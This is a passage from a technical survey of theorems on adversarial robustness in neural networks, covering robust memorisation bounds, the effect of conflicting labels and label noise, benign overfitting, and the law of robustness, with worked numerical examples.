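For a finite training set, the corresponding question is how large a network must be for robust memorisation. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* shows that a sufficiently deep network of width d + 6 can robustly memorise n training inputs in d dimensions at any ℓ₂ radius below s/2. Width here is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. For each training input, the network computes a function that equals the input's label inside a ball around it and drops to zero just outside. It does this by approximating the squared distance to the input one coordinate at a time.

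A narrower network faces an obstacle in its first layer. If that layer has k units and k is less than d, it flattens some directions of the input space, and points that differ only in those directions become identical. The balls around two differently labelled inputs must not overlap after the flattening. For widths from 7 to d + 5, the theorem guarantees a suitable network if

radius / s ≤ n^(−2/(k − 6)) / (8√(ed)), where e = 2.718.

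Conversely, if k is less than d and the radius exceeds 2,416 n^(−2/k) times s, there is a dataset that no network of width k can robustly memorise, whatever its depth. The dataset covers two concentric spheres in k + 1 dimensions, with one label on the inner sphere and another on the outer. A first layer with k units must give the same output for points that differ only along some direction of this space. Along that direction, a point in the ball around an inner data point and a point in the ball around an outer one get the same output. Together, the two results show that the width must grow with the logarithm of n to keep the radius a fixed fraction of s.

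The constants matter at realistic sizes. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, a width of 100 guarantees a radius of about 0.0011s. The impossibility result still holds at this size but is almost vacuous, because even for a radius close to s/2 it excludes only widths of one and two.

All these radii are proportional to s. With s = 2, the wide network can have any radius below 1, and the network of width 100 is guaranteed a radius of 0.0022. Adding a conflicting pair with δ = 0.02 reduces s to 0.02 and these figures to 0.01 and 0.000022. Robust memorisation concerns the recorded labels, so it doesn't matter here whether the conflict comes from ambiguity or a mistake.

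Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count parameters instead of width. They express everything through the ratio ρ of the desired radius to its upper limit, s/2. Up to logarithmic factors and an extra term of size d for the input layer, every dataset has a robustly memorising network with

- √n parameters, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d);
- nd^(1/4)ρ^(1/2) parameters, if ρ is between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), although the network may then be wrong on an arbitrarily small part of each ball;
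- nd²ρ⁴ parameters, if ρ is larger.

Fitting n arbitrary labels takes about √n parameters even without robustness, and robustness requires no extra parameters when ρ is small enough. The construction projects the inputs to a few dimensions and divides that space into a grid. When ρ is small, the grid can be positioned so that every ball lies inside a single cell, and the network only has to memorise one label per cell. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers, however, ρ must be below 7 × 10⁻⁸. The largest radius that requires no extra parameters is then 7 × 10⁻⁸ with s = 2, and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with a conflicting pair at δ = 0.02.

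Kim and colleagues also show why a large ρ requires a wide first layer. In their example, the origin has one label and the d standard unit vectors have another, so s = 1 and each ball has radius ρ/2. The difference between a point in a unit vector's ball and a point in the origin's ball can be any vector within ρ of that unit vector. A first layer with m units maps two points to the same output if their difference lies in a certain subspace of at least d − m dimensions, so none of these differences may lie in it. Every such subspace comes within √(m/d) of some standard unit vector, so m must be at least ρ²d.

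If the desired radius stays fixed, a conflicting pair raises ρ. The table shows this for a radius of 0.1 in ℓ₂, with d = 3,072 and more training inputs than dimensions.

| Separation s | ρ | First-layer width that some datasets need | Sufficient number of parameters, relative to s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 31 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 768 | 625 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1,967 | 4,096 |
| 0.2 or less | 1 or more | impossible | impossible |

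The widths are for the hardest dataset at each ρ, so adding one pair to an easy dataset may require much less extra width. The last row holds for every dataset because the radius has reached its limit of s/2.

Exact duplicates with different labels have s = 0 and fall outside the definitions in both papers. Kim and colleagues require all training inputs to be distinct, which also excludes harmless duplicates with the same label.

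### Test error and average adversarial distance

The theorems above show that errors can be kept at some distance. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on that distance for a distribution with no conflicting pairs. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and its class depends only on which sphere it is on. The classes are therefore 0.3 apart. A rule that checks whether an input's length exceeds 1.15 classifies every input correctly, even after any change shorter than 0.15.

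Now suppose a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere. The average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The theorem states this up to a constant factor, and in simulations with a million random points the factor was close to one.

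The proof uses a known isoperimetric inequality. For a fixed μ, errors are on average farthest from the other points when they form a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimensions, even a small cap extends almost to the equator. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so most points lie close to any given equator. A cap covering 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, which in 500 dimensions is a height of 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.104.

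A classifier with 1% error therefore has errors within about 0.10 of an average point, even though the other class is 0.3 away. Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network on this task in 500 dimensions, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 50 million training points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. They searched for errors by taking gradient steps that stayed on the inner sphere, so every point they tried was a legitimate input of the same class. The mean distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

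The theorem gives an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error, and a lower error rate raises that bound. It gives no lower bound, since even very rare errors can lie close to typical inputs. The trained network was below its upper bound. It made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate is very probably below 3 in 10 million, which puts the bound at 0.22 or more. The network's true average distance is 0.18 or less, since the search may have missed closer errors.

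A simpler network shows more directly that there is no floor. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it classifies everything correctly only if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, it too made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its coefficients were outside this range. The errors in the coefficients cancel out on a typical input, but an attacker can move the input towards the axes where they do not.

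One conflicting pair has almost no effect on this theorem, which assumes nothing about separation. Suppose one training point on the inner sphere has the wrong label, and a network fits that label but classifies every point more than 0.1 away correctly. In 500 dimensions, the points within 0.1 make up less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the sphere, so the error rate and the average distance hardly change.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar ceiling explains errors on real data. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images and is on average 6.59 away from an image. Their trained convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robustness at that error rate than the network had. The ceiling for spheres does not carry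 over to digits, so something else must account for the network's short adversarial distances.

### The network size that robustness requires

Ordinary training produces networks far less robust than the classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem. On CIFAR-10, their normally trained network had 93.8% test accuracy, but an attack with radius 0.031 reduced it to zero. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed to maximise the loss, raised test accuracy under attack to 43.5% but lowered ordinary test accuracy to 83.5%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images, so much of its robustness did not extend to new images.

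Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. They found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped somewhat, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% with the best of their methods. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, suspect instead that networks of practical size cannot represent a robust classifier. They proved that about nd parameters are enough for a network to be robust around all n training inputs of dimension d, for any radius below s/4. For some distributions, a network that is also robust on unseen inputs must have a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d.

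This holds even if a flat plane separates the two classes perfectly. The proof works as follows:

1. Lay a grid with spacing of at least s over all coordinates except the last, and place one input near each grid point.
2. Shift each input very slightly up or down in the last coordinate, and let the direction of the shift determine its class. A threshold on the last coordinate then classifies every input correctly.
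3. An attacker can reverse such a tiny shift, so a robust classifier must give the right label to the unshifted grid point as well.
4. The labels on the grid can form any pattern. With K points along each axis there are K^(d − 1) grid points, and a network can produce all patterns on them only if it is exponentially large.

The resulting lower bound is on the order of s^(−(d − 1)/6) parameters, or more than 10⁵⁰⁰ for s = 0.1 and d = 3,072. With fewer parameters, adversarial risk on some of these distributions stays above a positive constant, even for arbitrarily small attack radii.

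The theorem proves that hard distributions exist, but it is not evidence that natural images are among them. Arbitrary labels on a grid are very unlike the relation between photographs and their subjects. Images may also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Li and colleagues show that if inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, the sufficient size grows exponentially with roughly k log d instead of d. They also prove a lower bound for this case, of the order of (s√(d/k))^(−k/2). MNIST images have 784 pixels, about 10 intrinsic dimensions and a measured separation of 0.737, which makes this expression far less than one, so networks of any size satisfy the bound. Their explanation for the gap remains a conjecture for image datasets.

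None of this requires a conflicting pair, but a pair increases the number of parameters sufficient for the guarantee. For general separated classes, that number grows like s^(−d), where s is the separation, so halving s multiplies it by 2^d. As in the other theorems about separation, the number grows this way because the guarantee covers every input.

### Gradient methods can choose a non-robust solution

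*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) describes data for which a small, robust network exists, and proves that gradient training still converges to a non-robust one. The lack of robustness therefore can't be explained by the network being too small. The data form K clusters in d dimensions, with centres of length √d that are nearly at right angles to each other. All points in a cluster share one label and are normally distributed around its centre.

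The robust network has one hidden unit per cluster, and at a typical input only the unit for that input's cluster is active. A perturbation must be longer than √d/8 to change the prediction. Points in different clusters are only a constant multiple of √d apart, so no classifier could withstand much larger perturbations.

The training theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. An earlier result shows that once the average loss is below 1/n, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the size of the weights while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. The paper proves that the network at every such point classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. It also proves that, if each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length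 at most a constant times √(d/K) changes nearly all of the predictions. With 100 clusters, this length is a tenth of √d, ignoring constants.

The reason can be seen in a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its label. It classifies the data correctly, but its output at any input is sensitive to changes in the direction of all K centres, although only one of them is relevant there. An attacker can therefore change the output by moving the input a little in all K directions at once. The networks at stationary points of the training problem have the same weakness, even though they are nonlinear, and adding hidden units does not remove it. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works for all typical inputs and for every network to which training might converge.

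When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule on the same data resists any perturbation of size up to a constant times √d. Separation is therefore enough to make a simple method robust, but not a network trained by gradient methods. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that training methods can cause a lack of robustness, though the result covers only two-layer networks and linearly separable data.

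A conflicting pair within a cluster violates the theorem's hypothesis. The proof adds up the influence of all training examples in a cluster and relies on their having the same label. For this reason the theorem limits the number of training examples, though the limit grows faster than any power of d. In an exponentially large sample, examples with both labels would appear close to the same cluster centre, which amounts to label noise. If training reaches a low loss despite a conflict, it still converges to a stationary point, and the resulting network has fitted the wrong label. But the theorem no longer establishes the network's accuracy on new inputs or its vulnerability. The paper calls the noisy case "very technically challenging", and the useful accuracy bounds it cites for nonlinear interpolating networks all require fewer training examples than dimensions.

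### Counting probability instead of the closest pair

Adversarial risk depends on how much probability lies close to another class, not only on the closest pair. A theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most *a* + *b* at radius *r* under two conditions. Each class must have a set that contains all but a fraction *a* of its probability, and at most a fraction *b* of any class's probability can lie within 2*r* of the other classes' sets. The classifier predicts a class at points within *r* of that class's set, except where these neighbourhoods overlap.

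Suppose one in 5,000 dog pictures is identical to some cat picture, and all other dogs and cats are more than 2r apart. The separation is zero, so Yang and colleagues' theorem does not apply at any radius. For the new theorem, we can leave the ambiguous pictures out of the dog set. This gives a = 0.0002, and b is also 0.0002 because these pictures lie inside the cat set, so some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most 0.0004. If instead a tenth of all dogs lay within 2r of a cat, b would be at least 0.1 and the guarantee would be much weaker, even with the same minimum separation.

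Pal and colleagues also proved a condition that any robust classifier requires. If inputs are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1 and a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most a at ℓ₂ radius r, then at least one class has at least 1 − a of its probability in a set whose volume is at most e^(−dr) times that of the region where the classifier predicts that class. Here d is the input dimension. The set is small because an input that stays correctly classified after every change of length up to r must lie at least r from the region's boundary, and in high dimensions removing a layer of thickness r from a region removes nearly all its volume. For CIFAR images and r = 0.01, which corresponds to about 0.55 on the usual pixel scale, e^(−dr) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

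They call this property concentration. It contradicts the assumptions behind several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. One of these, by Shafahi and colleagues, concerns classes spread over a cube with sides of length 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, an input from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within r with probability at least

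1 − Ue^(−πr²)/(2πr),

where U is the highest probability density of the class. When the density is moderate, this is close to one for large r. When the class occupies a tiny volume, U is enormous, the expression is negative, and the bound is true but vacuous.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested which case applies to photographs. They say "localised" instead of "concentrated" because "concentration of measure" already means something else, that most points lie close to every large set. For each class, they measured the volume of a box around all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. In a dataset of vegetable seeds, the average volume was e^(−0.80d) at a resolution of 32 × 32 and e^(−2.91d) at 96 × 96. With the 32 × 32 volume and a typical squared change of 0.0001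 per colour value, Shafahi and colleagues' lower bound on a probability is about −10¹⁰⁶⁶, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

The measured volumes are probably underestimates. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 numbers, and the researchers had to create about 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. So few independent images can hardly show how far a class extends in every direction. Still, the volume would have to be larger by an extreme factor for the bound to be informative.

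Two classes can occupy the same small region, so localisation alone does not make a robust classifier possible. The sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for natural images. The theory therefore leaves open whether a robust classifier exists for these images, and they turned to attacks on trained networks. For one classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 × 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 × 400.

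The conclusion that attacks get easier as the dimension grows depends on the measure of distance. The larger image has 39 times as many numbers, so the ℓ₂ length of the adversarial change rose from 0.15 to 0.29. Distances between images also grow, by a factor of about 6 if each pixel differs by the same amount as before. Relative to the separation between classes, the length of the adversarial change therefore fell to about a third of its earlier value. These results are for particular networks, and a robust classifier could still exist at every resolution.

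The following table lists the theorems with the effect of one conflicting pair at distance δ.

| Result | Assumption | Conclusion | Effect of one conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | True classes at least 2r apart | An accurate classifier with radius r exists | Ambiguity lowers r to δ/2; a wrong label leaves the theorem true, but interpolating networks cannot match its classifier |
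| *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* | s > 0 in the training set | A wide enough network exists for any radius below s/2 | The radius must be below δ/2 |
| Kim and colleagues | All training inputs distinct | Network size depends on ρ, the radius divided by s/2 | ρ rises; robust memorisation is impossible once it reaches 1 |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres, error rate μ | Ceiling on the average adversarial distance | Almost none |
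| Li and colleagues | True classes at least s apart | Some distributions need exponentially large networks | Ambiguity multiplies the sufficient size by (s/δ)^d |
| *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* | One label per cluster | Training finds an accurate but non-robust network | The assumption is false, so nothing follows |
| Pal and colleagues | Little probability near other classes | A classifier with adversarial risk of at most a + b exists | The bound rises by about the share of probability affected |

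## Theorems about networks that fit wrong labels

When the true classes are well separated, a robust classifier exists, but a network that interpolates wrong labels cannot be as robust. How much robustness the network loses depends on how many inputs lie close to a wrongly labelled training example. Ordinary test error does not reliably indicate this number, because a function can fit wrong labels and still be correct almost everywhere.

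### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy labels exactly with little or no rise in ordinary test error. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) constructed two simple rules that achieve or nearly achieve this. One rule divides the input space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training examples at the corners. Inside each simplex, it interpolates linearly between the corners' labels, which are 0 or 1, and predicts class 1 where the result exceeds ½.

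If a whole simplex belongs to class 0 but one of its d + 1 corners is labelled 1, the interpolated value exceeds ½ only in a half-size copy of the simplex at that corner. This copy takes up 1/2^d of the volume, which is a quarter in two dimensions and about a millionth in 20. The nearest-neighbour rule would misclassify about 1/d of the simplex.

The other rule averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, with weights that become infinite as the distance goes to zero. At a training example, that example's own label outweighs all others, so the rule interpolates. A short distance away, the labels of the other neighbours together outweigh it. With a suitable k, the rule's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

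*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies deep networks with binary weights whose true labels come from a small network of the same kind. It proves that both the smallest interpolating network and a typical random one overfit in a "tempered" way, meaning that their error is above the optimum but well below that of guessing. If each label is wrong independently with probability η, the error is close to 2η(1 − η) on equally noisy test labels, which corresponds to about η on true labels. With 5% noise, these figures are 9.5% and 5%. The theorem covers only training sets without conflicting exact duplicates.

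### Errors close to every input

Belkin and colleagues also proved that, with enough training data, an interpolating rule makes errors close to every input. They assume that the inputs have a positive density on a bounded region and that every input has some chance of being mislabeled. For any distance, however small, it is then very likely that a large enough training set will produce a rule with an error within that distance of every input in the region.

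The proof covers the region with finitely many small balls. Each ball has a positive chance of receiving a wrongly labelled training example, so with enough data every ball contains one. An interpolating rule reproduces the wrong label, so every input in the ball is close to an error. If the rule also approaches the optimal test error, the total probability of its errors goes to zero even as they come to lie near every input in the region. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' observation that random noise rarely causes an error, while a directed search finds one nearby.

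More data also turns ordinary label noise into conflicting pairs. As correctly labelled examples accumulate around a wrongly labelled one, the distance δ to the closest of them shrinks toward zero. Fitting both labels requires a slope of at least 2/δ, which therefore grows without limit. But the theorem doesn't give a sample size, so it leaves open whether 50,000 images are enough for this effect to matter.

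### How much data makes the risk large

Sanyal and colleagues supplied a sample size. Suppose there are K balls of radius r/2, where r is the attack radius, with these properties:

- together they contain at least a share c₁ of the probability;
- each contains at least c₂/K;
- all inputs within one ball have the same true class.

Labels are wrong independently with probability η, and F is the chance of failure one is willing to accept. If the number of training examples n is at least

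(K / (ηc₂)) ln(K/F),

then with probability at least 1 − F, every classifier that interpolates them has an adversarial risk of at least c₁. The reason is that so many examples very probably put a wrong label in every ball, and any two points in a ball are at most r apart.

For example, suppose the data consist of 1,000 equally likely balls, with 5% noise and F = 0.01. Then about 230,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable. With ten balls, one for each of ten classes, about 1,400 are enough.

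Paleka and Sanyal doubt that real data meet these conditions. In CIFAR-10, distances between images of different classes are similar to distances within a class, so a ball that contains many images of one class will probably contain images of other classes too. Balls whose diameter equals the usual attack radius avoid this problem, because that radius is far below the separation of the CIFAR-10 training set. But most such balls would contain at most one image, and K would have to be enormous.

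Their own theorem removes both the requirement that each ball has enough probability and the requirement that it has a single class. It uses the covering number N of a region C, which is the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that together contain C. Let μ(C) be the probability that a random input falls in C. If

n ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) ln(2N/F),

then with probability at least 1 − F, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. For two classes the proof goes as follows:

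1. One class has at least half of the probability in C. Call it class 0 and ignore the other.
2. Cover the class-0 part of C with N balls, and discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of its probability. The discarded balls hold less than half of it in total, so the remaining balls hold at least half.
3. Very probably, at least μ(C)n/4 training examples come from the class-0 part of C. Each of them lands in a given remaining ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least η/(2N). For the stated n, the chance that some remaining ball gets no such example is at most F/2.
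4. Every class-0 input in a remaining ball is therefore within r of a class-0 example that the classifier assigns to the other class. These inputs make up at least half of one half of μ(C).

Inputs from the other class may lie in the same balls, because the argument compares class-0 inputs only with class-0 examples.

For a covering number of 1,000, 5% noise, a failure probability of 1% and a region that contains the whole distribution, the theorem requires 160,000 × ln 200,000 examples, or about 1.95 million, for an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. About 98,000 of these examples would have wrong labels, an average of almost 100 per ball. The theorem requires so many examples because it allows for balls that rarely receive one.

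Choosing a smaller region can greatly reduce the number of examples the theorem requires. If a fifth of all inputs lie in a single ball of radius r/2, then N = 1 for that ball, and about 4,200 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 0.05. The theorem is therefore most useful for inputs that come in tight clusters, such as many near-copies of the same picture.

Random label noise is almost as harmful as the worst possible noise. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with an adversary who chooses where to add the same number of wrongly labelled examples. If the attack radius doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor, random noise causes at least half the adversarial risk that this adversary can.

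Noise that affects only rare inputs can do much less damage. In another of their examples, half of the probability lies in A short intervals and the other half in B short intervals, where B is much larger than A. Noise spread over all the intervals forces a constant adversarial risk. If the same share of labels is wrong but the errors fall only in the B rare intervals, some interpolating classifier has a risk of the order of A/B, because each wrong label exposes only a small amount of probability to attack. People probably mislabel unusual images more often than typical ones, so human errors may be less harmful than random ones, as the experiments in the same paper suggest.

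### Robust interpolation in high dimensions

For images, the covering number makes the required sample size enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to explain an effect that appears with 50,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ attack radius of 0.2. Their estimate is higher than necessary, since an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2, and 5⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁵⁴⁸ of these cover all possible images. Even 10⁵⁴⁸ examples would be far too many to collect.

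Real images occupy only a small part of this space, which could reduce the covering number. If they effectively varied in k dimensions, the theorem would predict that multiplying the attack radius by 4 has the same effect as multiplying the label noise by about 4^k. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a network reached 80% adversarial error with 70% label noise at radius 0.001 and with 10% label noise at radius 0.004. These results would make k about 1.4, which is far too low for photographs.

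A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal give a counterexample in which inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions and the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. For any ℓ₂ attack radius below ¼ and any noise rate, with high probability some classifier fits every label in a training set of 1.01^d examples, and its adversarial risk goes to zero as d grows. This classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled examples, whose neighbourhoods together contain almost no probability in high dimensions, even when there are exponentially many of them. For d = 3,072, 1.01^d is about 2 × 10¹³, nearly 400 million times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

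In this example, almost all of the sphere belongs to one class, so the true class boundary adds little risk of its own. The example still shows that no result covering every distribution and every interpolating classifier can guarantee a constant adversarial risk from label noise when the number of examples grows only polynomially with d.

### The shape of the fit around a wrong label

Paleka and Sanyal propose that the missing part of the explanation is inductive bias, the tendency of training to choose some interpolating classifiers over others. They illustrate this with inputs on a horizontal line of length W in the plane. The true class is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half, and an attacker can move inputs in any direction, including off the line.

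One classifier errs only at the wrongly labelled examples. An attacker can move any input within r of such an example onto it, so each wrong label makes a stretch of length 2r vulnerable. Another kind of classifier assigns class 1 to a T-shaped region at each class-0 example that has the wrong label. The stem of the T is extremely thin and touches the line only at the example, but less than r above the line it widens into a head that extends a distance γ to each side. An attacker can push any input below the head straight up into it, so each wrong label makes a stretch of length 2γ vulnerable.

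Suppose W = 100, r = 1 and γ = 10, and two well-spaced class-0 examples have wrong labels. They cause an adversarial risk of 4% for the first classifier and 40% for the second, although both have zero ordinary test error. In general, a number of training examples proportional to 1/η is enough to give every interpolating classifier of the T-shaped kind a constant adversarial risk. The expected number of wrong labels among that many examples is also constant.

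The theorem assumes the T shape rather than deriving it from training. To support this assumption, Paleka and Sanyal trained a small network with 10% label noise on 50 points lying near a plane in three dimensions, and found broad misclassified regions just off the plane. They conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer of k units, poly(k, d)/η training examples are enough to guarantee constant adversarial risk.

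Whether a learner can fit wrong labels also depends on the kind of function it can use. In an example by Sanyal and colleagues, inputs lie near whole numbers, and the label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number have an odd sum. A learner restricted to rules of this form cannot fit scattered wrong labels, and with enough data the best-fitting rule has zero adversarial risk. A learner that can assign labels to arbitrary intervals can fit every training label and still have zero test error, but any such fit has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1.

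### The cost of interpolation in regression

In regression, where outputs are numbers, one can study partial fits as well as exact ones. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube and that each recorded output is a smooth function of the input plus random noise with standard deviation σ. In place of adversarial risk, they use the expected squared error at the worst point within r of a random input. They ask how small any method can make this error for the least favourable smooth function.

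Without a requirement to fit the data, the answer is of the order of

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where β measures the smoothness of the true function. The first term is the unavoidable effect of the attack, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from n examples. Exact interpolation does not change the second term, so in the absence of an attack, overfitting can be benign here too.

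With an attack, fitting has an additional cost. Suppose the function must come within t of every recorded output. If a training example lies within r of the input and its noise is larger than t, the attacker can move to that example and find an error of at least the difference. Peng and Yang show that this cost, averaged over inputs, is the only addition to the rate. It depends on t as follows:

- If t is at least a certain multiple of √(ln n), the rate does not change.
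- If t is at least a constant but at most of the order of (ln n)^u with u below ½, and r is at least about n^(−1/d), the extra error shrinks more slowly than any power of n.
- If t is at most a constant multiple of σ, which includes exact interpolation, the extra error is of the order of nr^d as long as nr^d is small. Once nr^d reaches a constant, the extra error no longer goes to zero, and once nr^d exceeds a multiple of ln n, the extra error grows like ln(nr^d).

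The largest of n normally distributed noise values is about σ√(2 ln n), or 4.7σ for n = 50,000. With a tolerance that large, the function hardly has to fit the noise, so the result is little evidence that a function can fit most of the noise and remain robust.

Up to a constant factor, an attacker can reach nr^d training examples from a typical input, so more data can hurt. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the true function is constant and r = 0.01, then about 20 of 1,000 training examples lie within reach, and the expected value of the largest squared noise among them is about 5σ². With 100,000 examples, about 2,000 lie within reach and this expected value rises to about 13σ². An exact interpolator has at least this error, whereas a method that averages out the noise improves with more data.

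Peng and Yang observed the same effect in simulations with one-dimensional inputs. At r = 0.1, the median worst-case error of an interpolating method rose from 1.23 to 2.25 as the training set grew from 80 to 300 examples. For a similar method that does not interpolate, it fell from 0.19 to 0.12. They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. As training increased from 30 to 1,000 passes through the data, the network's ordinary error rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while its worst-case error at r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04.

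They conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. This follows for a fixed dimension and growing n, but it has little bearing on raw images. Ignoring constants, the radius at which the extra error stops vanishing is n^(−1/d). For 50,000 examples, that is 0.0045 in two dimensions, 0.34 in ten and 0.996 in 3,072. At the usual attack radius of 0.031, the effect would be visible only if images varied in very few dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal met the same difficulty in classification.

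### The law of robustness

Another group of theorems bounds the Lipschitz constant L of the fitted function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with p adjustable parameters of moderate size that depend smoothly on those parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If such a function has an average squared training error of at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

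L ≥ (ε/σ)√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The condition about the noise level is essential. If labels are ±1 and 5% are wrong, the average label is 0.9 where the true class is +1 and −0.9 where it is −1. A function that outputs these averages has a squared error of 0.19, which equals σ². If the classes are well separated, such a function can have a small Lipschitz constant and few parameters, so no lower bound could hold at or above this error. To get below 0.19 on the training set, a function must match some of the noise. An interpolating function matches all of it, which makes ε equal to σ². Ambiguity also counts as noise, since the same truly ambiguous picture can receive different labels.

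The distribution of inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. High-dimensional spheres and normal distributions have this property, and the theorem allows mixtures of such distributions. The idea of the proof is simplest for random labels of ±1:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing any labels. By isoperimetry, it cannot be +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. One of these sets has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
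2. If both labels are common among the n examples, the chance that this function fits all of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains, for this purpose, about e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²).
4. This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently L is at least about √(nd/p).

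A larger model can therefore be smoother. For 50,000 inputs with 3,072 coordinates, scaled to a length of about 1, the bound √(nd/p) is 55 with 50,000 parameters, 12 with a million and 1 with about 150 million. These values omit the constants, so only their ratios mean much. The trade-off is nearly the best possible for inputs on a sphere, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to place a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the bound, but stopping training once the error falls to the noise level does.

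A larger model cannot compensate for a conflicting pair, because the two-point bound holds for any number of parameters. Random inputs on a high-dimensional sphere don't have this problem, since they are very probably at least 1 apart.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their theorem with real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. If MNIST effectively has between 15 and 150 dimensions, nd is between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. In earlier experiments with adversarial training on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about 100 times as many as in the robustly trained networks of the time. The comparison uses test accuracy under attack in place of the theorem's training error and Lipschitz constant, and the effective dimension is a guess.

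Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the condition on the distribution and required only that inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. This weakens the lower bound to a constant times ε√(n/p), without the factor √d. They infer that on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and point to models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters that fit ImageNet robustly. But the weaker bound only allows such a fit and does not prove that one exists for a given distribution.

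They also proved that L is at least a constant times εn^(1/d) for every function that fits below the noise level, however many parameters it has. The two-point bound makes this plausible, because typical neighbours among n inputs in a d-dimensional ball are at most about n^(−1/d) apart, and label noise gives some neighbours different labels. The slope between those neighbours must be at least of the order of n^(1/d). Doubling this bound takes 2^d times as much data. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 2.95 in ten dimensions and only 1.004 in 3,072. Wu and colleagues suggest reducing the training set or adding artificial coordinates when n is too large for the dimension, but in raw pixel space the bound is far too weak to justify either.

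A small Lipschitz constant on its own does not ensure good predictions on new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared error. For a function that interpolates noisy labels, they show that the worst-case error within r is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

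σ² − (Lr)².

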